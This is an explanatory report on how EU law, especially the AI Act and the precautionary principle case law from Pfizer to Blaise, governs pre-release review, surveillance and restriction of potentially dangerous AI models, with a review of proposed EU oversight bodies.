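# Precautionary review and surveillance of AI systems, and its fit with EU law

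## What would a precautionary review of an AI system involve?

In a precautionary review, a public body examines the harm an AI system might do before anyone has shown that the harm will occur. The review body may be a panel of scientists, an office inside a ministry or an agency with powers of its own. It may only report its findings, or it may decide what happens next. Officials then continue with surveillance, which in this field means monitoring AI systems and the companies behind them for as long as the systems are in use, rather than watching people. Proposals for such bodies typically concern "potentially influential" AI systems, whose capabilities, reach or role could affect many people or important institutions. EU law has no category of that name, so what a review body may lawfully do depends on which existing legal categories the system falls into.

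### The legislator's choice

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The company's tests show that it finds security flaws in software far faster than earlier models did. Some outside experts believe that an unskilled attacker could use it to shut down a hospital. Others believe that ordinary defences would hold, and that hospitals would use the model to fix their security flaws first. No such attack has happened. The case is invented, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names cyber offence among the large-scale harms, along with chemical and biological incidents, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

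A legislator could forbid the release until the doubt is resolved, or allow it and respond if an attack comes. A ban would deprive hospitals of a useful tool if the pessimists are wrong, but permission may be hard to reverse if they are right, because nobody can retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The remaining option is to have someone examine the model first and monitor it afterwards. This makes sense only if a plausible finding would change the decision. The examination wastes money if the legislator would allow the release regardless, and it has the same effect as a ban if no finding could reassure them.

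### Prevention and precaution

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. When authorities know both the probability and the severity, their task is prevention. If an attack would do €1 billion of damage and, based on experience, has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €1 million a year. Judged on money alone, a safeguard that removes the danger is worth buying if it costs less than that. For the new model, one expert might put the probability at one in ten and another at one in 100,000. The expected loss is then either €100 million or €10,000 a year, and there is no record of past attacks to show which estimate is right.

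In *The precautionary principle*, an analysis for the European Parliament, Bourguignon (2015) uses "uncertainty" for cases where harm is likely but its probability is unknown. Bourguignon uses "ignorance" for cases where even the kind of harm is unknown, as it would be if an AI model had an ability that nobody had thought to test. Both may call for precaution.

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before science has established that it will occur. The readings Bourguignon describes range from the mildest, in which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, to the strictest, in which authorities must legislate until someone has proved that no hazard exists. Critics mainly attack the strict reading. They argue that science never reaches complete certainty, so the principle could apply to any activity, and that a strict version would deprive society of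 products as useful as antibiotics and vaccines.

That objection has less force against a review than against a ban, because the principle does not prescribe any particular measure. According to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a decision to fund research or to inform the public of a possible danger can be a precautionary act. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* rules out waiting to see what happens but accepts active waiting, with continuous monitoring and assessment. According to the same study, precaution is hard to separate from prevention because all science carries some doubt. A single model can also move from precaution to prevention once investigators have counted enough attacks to estimate their frequency, because the uncertain risk has then become a known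 one.

Scholars and policymakers have disagreed for some years about whether the precautionary principle suits AI at all. Florin (2022), in *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems*, argued for considering it in some applications because digital technologies can spread faster than researchers can gather solid evidence of their effects. Florin also rejected the complaint that precaution hinders innovation, arguing that a duty to avoid harm would encourage developers to invent better safeguards. In 2019, the Commission's own expert group recommended a precautionary approach for AI applications that pose "unacceptable" risks or threaten substantial harm. The Commission ignored this recommendation in its 2020 White Paper, the blueprint for the AI Act, as Smuha (2025) recounts in *The European Union's AI Act*.

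### Before release and afterwards

The AI Act distinguishes between the periods before and after a system or model is "placed on the market", which happens when its provider, the company or person that develops and markets it, first makes it available in the EU. Review before that point is strict for medicines, whose makers must prove they are safe before selling them. This reverses the usual burden of proof. For most other products, consumers must show that something already on sale is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidance. Conformity assessment is a common arrangement between these two, in which the provider or an outside body checks before sale that a product meets legal requirements.

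After release, market surveillance authorities check products already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. Review before release can prevent irreversible harm, but examiners see the model only under test. Officials monitoring it after release can see how people actually use it, including in ways no tester imagined, though some of the damage may already have happened. General-purpose models need both review and monitoring more than most products do, because they can be used in so many ways and providers keep changing them after release. The AI Act places more emphasis on the later stage. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that companies must notify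 the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

### Measures in order of intrusiveness

Authorities have many options short of a ban. The table orders the main measures by how much each usually restricts the developer, using the hospital example throughout.

| Measure | What it would mean for the model in the example |
|---|---|
| Information duty | The company hands over its test results and technical documents. |
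| Outside examination | Independent experts run their own tests on the model. |
| Monitoring | The company keeps reporting incidents, and officials repeat the tests as the model changes. |
| Conditions on release | The company may release the model only with changes, such as a block on requests for attack code, or only to vetted customers. |
| Suspension | Release or supply stops until a set date or until the company has met a condition. |
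| Withdrawal | The company must take the model off the market. A recall goes further and reaches copies that customers already have. |
| Ban | Nobody may supply or use a model of this kind. |

The measures in the table from conditions on release onward are intrusive, meaning that they directly limit a developer or user. Those above that row are meant to produce knowledge. The order is only a rule of thumb, since ten years of close monitoring may cost a company more than a week's suspension. The mildest measure is also not always enough. The Commission wrote in 2000 that authorities should consider less restrictive alternatives that give equivalent protection, but that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response.

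Documents have limits as evidence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that a provider's safety record rests on judgements about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires providers to disclose these judgements as decisions. An examiner who receives only the results may never learn that stopping the tests at a different point would have changed them. Martino Lena also notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would combine examination with monitoring.

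### Why an examination is itself a burden

A review places a burden on the developer. If the company has to hold the model back during the tests, it loses sales, rivals may catch up, and hospitals that would have used the model to repair their software have to wait. Staff must answer questions, prepare documents and set up access, and evaluations of a large model use computing time that someone has to pay for. Even the lightest measure in the table takes work. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* observes that the first formal requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

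A review also risks leaking secrets. A serious examination may require access to the model's internal files, its training methods and unpublished results about its weaknesses. Competitors would pay for the first two, and an attacker would want the third. Every additional person or computer with access increases the risk of a leak, so a careless review of a dangerous model could help cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Secure premises and duties of confidentiality reduce that risk but make the review more expensive.

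The EU law requirement of proportionality applies to reviews as well as bans. A measure must suit its aim and burden people no more than the aim requires, so a full examination of every minor chatbot would be hard to justify.

### The EU law behind the question

The EU's treaties rank above its regulations. All Member States must agree to the treaties and ratify them. The EU can pass laws only in the areas where the treaties authorise it to, which the European Commission's *Types of EU law* calls the principle of conferral. A regulation, such as the AI Act, binds everyone it covers throughout the EU without further national law.

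The European Union's *Set-up and location* describes how the EU institutions divide their work. The Commission, the EU's main executive body, proposes laws and makes sure that countries apply them. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, in which national ministers meet, adopt those laws. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and reviews the legality of what the institutions do. More than 30 decentralised agencies, including the European Medicines Agency, contribute expertise and help carry out policies. Each agency has its own legal personality, so it is legally separate from the Commission. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission rather than a decentralised agency, and under the AI Act any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

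Officials who apply a law use powers it already contains, as the AI Office did when it sent those first requests on 24 August 2026. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* explains that Parliament and Council may also authorise the Commission to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts. The Commission may also receive power to adopt implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Under the AI Act, for example, it must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where equivalent duties in other product laws may replace certain duties in the Act. Delegated acts cannot change the Act's essential elements, and a new power to forbid releases would very probably count as essential.

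That requires the legislators to amend the Act itself, on a proposal from the Commission. They did so in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position, already agreed with the Council, on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

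### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product safety legislation, with stricter requirements for higher risks. The Act prohibits nine practices, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Other systems are classed as high-risk because of their use, for example in sorting job applications or assisting surgery, and their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. Chatbots and some other systems have transparency duties, and the rest have no new duties. Most prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the transparency rules since August 2026. According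 to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the Omnibus, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Separate rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All providers of these models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Their providers must also evaluate and attack-test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Office can take measures ranging from requesting information to having a model withdrawn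 or recalled. The model in the hospital example falls under the systemic-risk rules if it is capable enough, and a company that builds it into a recruitment tool may have to meet the high-risk rules too.

### Three legal questions

With its current powers, the AI Office could certainly ask for documents about that model and for access to test it. It is less clear how much further it could go on suspicion alone, because its powers exist to enforce the provider's duties, and a provider may have met every duty and still be about to release a dangerous model.

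A general requirement of official approval before release would probably require amending the EU AI Act, because the Act doesn't cover most testing and development that happens before a system reaches the market.

The treaties also limit what Parliament and the Council can enact. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market, and Smuha considers it uncertain whether that article can support aims unrelated to the market. Creating a separate agency with the power to stop a release would also raise the question of how much discretion the treaties let legislators give such a body.

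These routes also differ greatly in speed. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in 2025, and it became law in July 2026. The AI Act took more than three years from first draft to signature. For a treaty change, every Member State must agree to it and ratify it, in some cases after a referendum.

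## When does EU law allow precautionary action, and must review come before restriction?

The precautionary principle entered the EU treaties in 1992 as part of environmental policy. It is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, alongside the preventive action and "polluter pays" principles. The treaties mention it nowhere else and do not define it, but Article 191 requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and of the benefits and costs of both action and inaction.

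The Court of Justice soon applied the same reasoning to health. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of "mad cow" disease, while scientists were still unsure how dangerous it was to people. The Court upheld the ban in 1998, holding that the institutions may protect health before a risk is fully apparent. According to EUR-Lex, the precautionary principle in practice also covers consumer policy and food law.

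The precautionary principle guides how authorities use the powers that a treaty or law already gives them, but it does not give them new ones. To suspend a general-purpose model, the AI Office would need a power in the AI Act. It could then cite precaution as a reason for using that power before the evidence was complete. Parliament and the Council have more freedom, because they can create the power themselves.

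### The Commission's conditions

Under the European Commission's 2000 Communication, authorities may invoke the precautionary principle when they have identified a potentially harmful effect and evaluated the available scientific data, but the risk remains too uncertain to determine. Even a minority scientific view can count if the scientists who hold it are credible. Whether to act is then a political decision, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept, and authorities may decide to do nothing.

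If the authorities do act, the measure must meet the same conditions as any other measure against a risk. The table applies these conditions to the hospital example, assuming an authority with the necessary power wants to suspend the new model.

| Condition | What it would mean for the suspension |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | The suspension fits the level of protection that the EU has chosen and does not aim at zero risk. |
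| Non-discrimination | A rival model with the same abilities receives the same treatment, wherever its provider is based. |
| Consistency | The suspension is comparable with measures against similar dangers that scientists understand better. |
| Costs and benefits | Officials compare acting with not acting, and count the software repairs that hospitals would have to postpone. |
| Later review | Officials reconsider the suspension as new evidence arrives. |
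| Burden of proof | Officials may make the provider responsible for producing the missing evidence. |

Some of these conditions are flexible. The comparison of costs and benefits need not be purely economic, and the Commission gives public health more weight than economic interests. A measure subject to later review needs no fixed expiry date and may last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk unacceptable. The Commission wanted authorities to decide case by case whether producers must prove safety, unless a law already requires approval before sale.

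Proportionality is the condition companies are most likely to argue about in court. EU judges check whether a measure suits its aim, whether a milder measure would achieve that aim, and whether the measure's disadvantages are out of proportion to it. In technical fields, however, the EU institutions have wide discretion, and judges step in only if an institution has made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded them.

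### *Pfizer*: a ban against scientific advice

The leading case on how much evidence a ban needs concerned antibiotics in animal feed. For years, farmers had added small doses to make their animals gain weight faster. Pfizer Animal Health was the world's only producer of one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin. Since the 1970s, scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass their resistance on to people. Streptogramins, the family of medicines that includes virginiamycin, might then stop working for patients.

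Denmark banned virginiamycin first, relying on a report by its veterinary laboratory. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), a commentary in the *German Law Journal*, describes the evidence then before the EU institutions. In its report, the Danish laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins. In July 1998 the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It added that a full risk assessment would require measuring how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied briefly that the study contained nothing new.

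The Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December 1998, and left another four on the market. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the ban. The court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the president refused because he could not rule out a link between the feed and resistance in people, and the consequences for public health would be very serious.

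*Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002) carries the court's own summary of its 2002 decision to dismiss Pfizer's action. Pfizer had accused the institutions of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons. The court agreed that zero risk was not a lawful standard. A preventive measure cannot rest on scientifically unverified conjecture, and the word "risk" implies at least some probability of harm. But the institutions could act without proving that the harm was real or how serious it would be, provided they could show that they had made as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allowed and that it gave them sufficient grounds for concern.

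The court required the institutions, in making that assessment, to consult experts who are excellent, independent and transparent. The institutions may reject the experts' advice, because scientists do not carry political responsibility, but they must then give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The committee gave no reasons for dismissing the rat study, so its dismissal did not count as an opinion, and the institutions should normally have asked it again. The court excused them only because they already had enough information from the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments to evaluate the study.

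The court was more lenient about the conclusions the institutions drew. Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics would come and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The court answered that researchers had observed resistance worldwide and that it was virtually irreversible. It accepted that the institutions could try to keep as many antibiotics effective as possible, and that protecting the most vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim. Three scientific studies supported the link between the feed and resistance in people. None was conclusive, but the institutions did not have to postpone the ban for more research, and waiting for the harm itself would have defeated the purpose of the precautionary principle.

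The Council thus had evidence of how the harm could occur, but no measurement of how often it would. By analogy, a ban on the model in the hospital example would need more than speculation about what the model might do. Tests in which the model broke into copies of real hospital software would be much closer to the studies in *Pfizer*, even if nobody could say how many criminals would try the same attack.

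On the same day, the court decided a companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), about bacitracin zinc, another of the four banned antibiotics. The committee had given no opinion on this drug, but the court still upheld the ban because the institutions knew enough about related antibiotics and had excluded every additive that doctors also used in human medicine. With AI, a new model may appear before a committee has finished its report on the last one. Legislators could then use evidence about similar models, but they would have to identify the dangerous ability that the models share.

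### Where later judgments drew the line

In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), a Member State, Italy, had suspended trade in foods made from several types of genetically modified maize. Companies had brought these foods to market under a simplified EU procedure for products "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. Italy's national health institute had found traces of modified protein but no evidence that they endangered consumers. The Court of Justice ruled that a government could use the EU regulation's safeguard clause before the science was certain, but only if an assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed had produced specific evidence of a risk. It left the Italian judges to apply that test.

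*Artegodan* (2002) concerned appetite suppressants that the Commission had allowed to stay on the market in 1996, with conditions, but ordered withdrawn in 2000. By then the EU's medicines committee required stronger proof that such drugs worked over the long term. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00, T-76/00*, the committee and the Commission acknowledged that they had used exactly the same data both times. Their assessment of the acceptable risks had not changed either. The Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals, although it also described precaution as a general principle that protects public health, safety and the environment. In 2003 the Court of Justice upheld the result only because the Commission had lacked the power to order the withdrawals, so the lower court's reasoning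 about new evidence has less authority than if the higher court had confirmed it.

If judges applied that reasoning to AI, an authority could not withdraw its approval of a model merely because it had become more worried. It would need new test results, incident reports or knowledge of how people use the model, which usually come from surveillance.

The pesticide cases show that the EU can act on an incomplete risk assessment. In 2013 the Commission restricted several insecticides, including two made by Bayer, to protect bees. The European Food Safety Authority had found high acute risks from some uses and gaps in the data on others. Bayer challenged the restrictions and lost at first instance in 2018. EU approval had never been permanent, since the directive quoted in that judgment limited a substance's first approval to ten years. In 2021 the Court of Justice also ruled against Bayer. It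 held that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle presupposes scientific uncertainty.

The General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in *BASF Agro*, on the same day in 2018 that Bayer lost its first case. It did so because the Commission had not examined the consequences of acting and of not acting, although the Commission's own Communication required this. An authority with enough evidence of danger can therefore still lose if it ignores the negative effects of its measure. In the hospital example, those effects would include attacks that hospitals could have prevented with the model's help.

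In *Blaise* (2019), the Court of Justice considered whether a law can rely on tests that companies carry out themselves. Activists who had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in French shops argued in their defence that the EU's pesticide regulation violated the precautionary principle, partly because manufacturers supplied the safety studies. The Court found no grounds to invalidate the regulation. The law can require applicants to prove that their products are safe, but authorities must assess the evidence independently, consider other reliable research and not give the applicant's studies decisive weight. AI providers also do much of the testing of their own models, and a review that merely accepted their results would not meet the standard in *Blaise*.

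The precautionary principle can also count against an approval. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats it as an inner limit on the EU institutions' broad discretion. In 2007, for example, the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the Commission had not properly dealt with studies linking it to Parkinson's disease.

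### Whether review must come first

Supporters of review have a good argument from proportionality. If a month of testing would protect hospitals as well as a ban would, the ban is more burdensome than its aim requires. A review also supplies the evidence a later ban would need. In *Monsanto*, Italy had to point to specific signs of danger, and a government that has examined a model is more likely to have found such signs than one that has only read about it.

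The judgments, however, require a scientific assessment before a restriction, not a completed review. An existing committee can make that assessment from existing research. EU law does not require legislators to create a new review body, or wait for it to finish its work, before restricting AI systems.

The proportionality argument is also incomplete, because the Commission prefers the less restrictive alternative only where it gives equivalent protection, and testing a model already on sale protects nobody during the tests. The Commission wrote in 2000 that some risks can be reduced only at the moment of exposure, "that is to say immediately". It was referring to long-term damage to ecosystems, but the same is true of a model that nobody can retrieve once people have downloaded it.

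Reviewers can meet this objection by holding back the release until the tests are done, but such a suspension is an intrusive measure. The two experts put the annual chance of the €1 billion attack at one in ten and one in 100,000, so the expected loss over a six-month review is €50 million or €5,000. If holding the model back costs its maker and its customers €2 million, suspension is worth the cost only if the annual chance of an attack is above one in 250. Before attempting a full assessment, reviewers could therefore ask whether the chance is clearly above or clearly below that figure. Including harms that money cannot repair would lower the threshold.

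The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets a country adopt provisional restrictions before the scientific evidence is sufficient. The country must base them on the information it has, seek the missing evidence and review the restrictions within a reasonable time. The agreement does not cover software, but the Commission used it as a model in its Communication. The Commission added that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays in the research.

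Such measures can stay in force after the reasons for them have lapsed, or at least after the promise to reconsider them has. The Council called its 1998 ban on feed antibiotics interim, and the EU later banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. The science may well have supported that decision, but a provider whose model is suspended would still have reason to ask for a deadline and for a named body with the duty and funding to produce the evidence.

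EU law requires some assessment before any restriction, but not a full review. Authorities may restrict a product while the review continues if they have scientific grounds to fear serious harm and waiting would expose people to it. The full review should come first where the harm is doubtful, slow to appear or easy to undo.

### Harm to rights and democracy

Every court case so far in this section concerned health or the environment. An attack on a hospital would also endanger health, since patients could die. But a recruitment system that rejects women, or a chatbot that manipulates voters, may do serious harm without physically injuring anyone. Neither Article 191 nor the Commission's Communication mentions such harm.

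Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that the EU's digital laws have moved away from the precautionary principle. They compare the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, the EU's laws on personal data and online platforms. None of the three formally relies on the principle. Food and medicines law starts from scientific evidence of physical hazards, whereas the digital laws measure risk against constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy. Vargas and De Gregorio say the approach changed because digital harms are hard to quantify and because a few large companies hold most of the information and power. The laws therefore make companies assess the risks of their own products, which leaves regulators dependent on what the companies disclose. Medicines, by contrast, need a public agency's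 approval before they can be sold.

This account fits the rules on personal data better than the rules on the most capable AI models. Testers can measure whether such a model helps an attacker break into a network, and can repeat the test. Vargas and De Gregorio themselves see traces of precaution in the AI Act's prohibitions and in its technical threshold for models with systemic risk.

The contrast between science and values is also only partial. An investigator can count how often a recruitment system rejects equally qualified men and women, but deciding how much difference to tolerate is a value judgment. So was setting the acceptable level of antibiotic resistance in *Pfizer*, which the court left to politicians. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act gives no numerical threshold for bias or intrusion into privacy. Harm to democracy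 is harder to assess this way, because researchers would first have to agree on how to measure a chatbot's effect on an election.

In its guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices, the Commission cites the precautionary principle in Article 191 when it interprets the ban on manipulative systems, which applies only where the harm is significant. Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, calls this the Commission's first reference to the principle in relation to AI. The Commission infers from the principle that officials should consider indirect and systemic harm as well as immediate harm. It also recommends a case-by-case approach that takes the principle into account, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

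This use of precaution differs from the one in *Pfizer*. The guidelines widen the kinds of harm that count, but they do not settle how much evidence of harm an authority needs, and they do not bind the Court of Justice. Gulotta would go further and, for example, allow authorities to stop deepfake tools on platforms that minors use, because nobody yet knows the psychological effects. Under *Pfizer*, that ignorance alone would probably not be enough. Evidence from children already bullied with deepfake images would make a stronger case.

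Legislators do not always need the precautionary principle to protect rights. They prohibited social scoring because they considered it incompatible with human dignity and equality, and did not have to estimate how often it causes damage. Teichmann regards the Act's prohibitions as precautionary in effect, although the Act does not call them that. A prohibition based on rights must still be proportionate, but its defence in court would rest more on the importance of the right than on a forecast of harm.

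### Catastrophic risk and the duty to act

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to act against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. Its premise is that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero. In one 2022 survey that the paper cites, over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century. The paper then argues that precaution has become a general principle of international law, no longer confined to the environment. Human rights law already obliges states to protect life, and the paper argues that the precautionary principle extends this duty to threats that science has not confirmed.

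The claim about international law is the most disputed step. The Commission made the same claim in its 2000 Communication, but the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had declined to decide the question in a dispute over hormone-treated beef. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope.

Even if the duty exists, it does not determine which measure a state must take. A probability above zero would not support a ban under *Pfizer*, where the court required scientific grounds for the fear, and a survey of opinions is weak scientific evidence. Such evidence might well be enough to justify an investigation. The argument therefore supports a duty to review advanced models more readily than a duty to prohibit them. Druzin and his co-authors also object that the AI Act does not directly address extinction. The Commission reads the Act's rules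 on systemic risk as covering loss of control, but they require providers to manage the risk and do not forbid the most capable models.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophe but rejects the general principle. He mainly objects that a strict version forbids every option, because regulation is also dangerous. For example, banning the hospital model could leave security flaws in place for an attacker to find. He also suspects that supporters of precaution feel losses more keenly than missed benefits. He thinks they may distrust new technology because they assume that natural things are safer, as Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* recounts, and he points out that tobacco is natural but kills people.

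Sunstein proposed an anti-catastrophe principle in place of the general principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It applies where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Regulators then compare the worst outcome of each option and give special weight to avoiding the most terrible one. Suppose releasing the model could at worst lead to an attack costing €1 billion, while a ban would at worst cost €20 million in lost benefits. The comparison would favour the ban over release, and also over a review that might miss the danger, because the worst outcome of that review is still the €1 billion attack.

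The result changes if the ban could also lead to catastrophe. Criminals might obtain a similar model elsewhere and attack hospitals that had no comparable tool for defence. Both options would then have a worst case of €1 billion, so regulators could not choose between them by comparing worst cases. Sunstein allows for this by telling regulators to consider the cost of precautions and any catastrophic risks that the precautions create. A review is especially valuable here if it can replace complete uncertainty with even a rough probability, because regulators can then go back to weighing expected costs and benefits.

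### Whether precaution suits AI

Several critics reject precaution for AI because they think it would harm innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2019), an American think tank, complained that some policies focused too much on hypothetical worst cases and would slow the adoption of AI. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) explains how a precautionary default could do this. People learn by trial and error, so a law that forbids experiments in advance also prevents the discoveries they would have produced. On this view, the lost growth and welfare gains are themselves a risk to society.

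EU case law already addresses part of the complaint. A purely hypothetical worst case cannot justify a ban, and *BASF Agro* shows that a court may annul a restriction if nobody examined its drawbacks. The argument from trial and error also depends on people being able to correct their errors. They can do so when a chatbot gives bad restaurant advice, but much less so when a model helps someone release a virus. The critics are right, though, that holding back every new model for review would have much the same effect as a general ban on experiments, especially for small companies that cannot afford to wait.

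In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell argues that the precautionary principle produces the wrong kind of regulation for today's models. In Howell's view, the usual methods of risk management suited older AI systems, which analysed large data sets for known purposes. Large language models work differently, and Howell would regulate their specific applications case by case. That would work well for a recruitment tool, whose purpose and users are known, but less well for a general ability to write attack code, which exists before anyone has chosen an application and which a criminal will not submit for approval. The AI Act combines the two approaches, with rules for high-risk uses and separate rules for the models.

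The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports their conclusion that policymakers should not commit themselves based on speculative forecasts. The paper responds that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and that the first aim of regulation should be to produce the missing evidence.

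The two positions are closer than they seem. If no estimate can be trusted, showing that the model is safe is as hard as showing that a ban is proportionate. EU law does not require a numerical estimate for either. According to the Commission's Communication, a risk assessment may include qualitative evidence, and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body reached the same view in the hormones dispute. An examiner who cannot say how likely an attack on a hospital is may still be able to find out whether the model can carry one out, which defences stop it and how quickly hospitals could install them.

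## Which new review bodies have been proposed?

For almost ten years, legislators and scholars have been designing bodies that could employ such examiners. The designs differ in what triggers a review, when it takes place, what the reviewers may see, what they may decide, and who appoints and pays them. Reviewers need another authority to act on their findings if they cannot make decisions themselves, and they must rely on the developer's account of its product if they have no access to it.

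### Parliament's calls for an EU body

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. The agency would have supplied public authorities with technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, monitored the use of robots and recommended rules where necessary, but it could not have ordered a recall. Parliament wanted it to have its own budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts. Parliament also suggested a register of advanced robots, which the agency might run. In *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) compare such a register to car identification numbers, which help manufacturers find the vehicles they have to recall.

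The Commission saw no need for an agency and instead set up an expert advisory group, whose advice on precaution it later ignored in its White Paper.

Parliament returned to the subject in October 2020 with a resolution on the ethics of AI, with a draft regulation attached. An early version had proposed a European agency for AI. The final text instead asked each Member State to designate an independent supervisory authority, and left coordination to the Commission or to whichever EU bodies the legislators might choose. The national authorities would have assessed high-risk technologies for compliance and continued to monitor them, and developers could have applied for a European certificate of ethical compliance. This came closer to a review than the 2017 plan, because officials would have examined particular technologies. However, every Member State would have needed to find its own experts.

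The third attempt came during the negotiations on the AI Act. The Commission had proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, a committee of national authorities chaired by the Commission. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023), which two committees sent to the full Parliament that May, replaced the board with an AI Office, an independent EU body with legal personality. Each national supervisory authority would have had one vote on the office's management board, while the Commission and three other EU bodies would have attended without a vote. The report barred management board members from holding commercial interests related to the Act and required adequate funding for the office.

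Much of the office's work would have been coordination, but some of its tasks were close to surveillance. It would have monitored foundation models, as Parliament then called general-purpose models, and met regularly with their developers. It would also have defined what counts as a "large" training run (the computation that produces a model) and recorded the large runs it knew about, so officials could have started paying attention to a model before it was finished.

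The office's tasks did not include ordering a provider to stop. In the hospital example, it could have learned of the training run, questioned the company and published its concerns, but only a national authority could have taken measures against the model. The current AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has stronger powers over such models.

### A European Agency for AI

Stahl and his co-authors designed an agency in more detail as part of an EU-funded research project. They reviewed seven earlier proposals, including Parliament's 2017 agency and an American "FDA for Algorithms", named after the US Food and Drug Administration. They then drafted terms of reference and showed them to several groups. In March 2020 they met online with 13 of the roughly 30 members of the project's stakeholder board, who came from industry, civil society, policy and research. A focus group of five experts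 followed in June, and nine invited participants filled in a questionnaire. In August and September the team interviewed ten more experts, including policymakers, legal advisers and a member of parliament. The team also borrowed from the rules of existing EU agencies, such as those for cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

The consultation was small, and its participants were already involved in the subject. It could reveal flaws in the agency's design but not how much harm the agency would prevent. Stahl and colleagues leave open how to measure the success of such a body.

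The proposed agency would be independent and have 13 functions. For example, it would propose "red lines" that AI development should not cross, write common criteria for risk assessment and monitor how well conformity assessment works. It would also promote supervised trials of new systems. Parliament, the Commission and the Council would all appoint members of the management board for four-year terms, with an extra seat for the Council. A scientific committee would oversee the quality of the work. The article does not settle who would pay for the agency.

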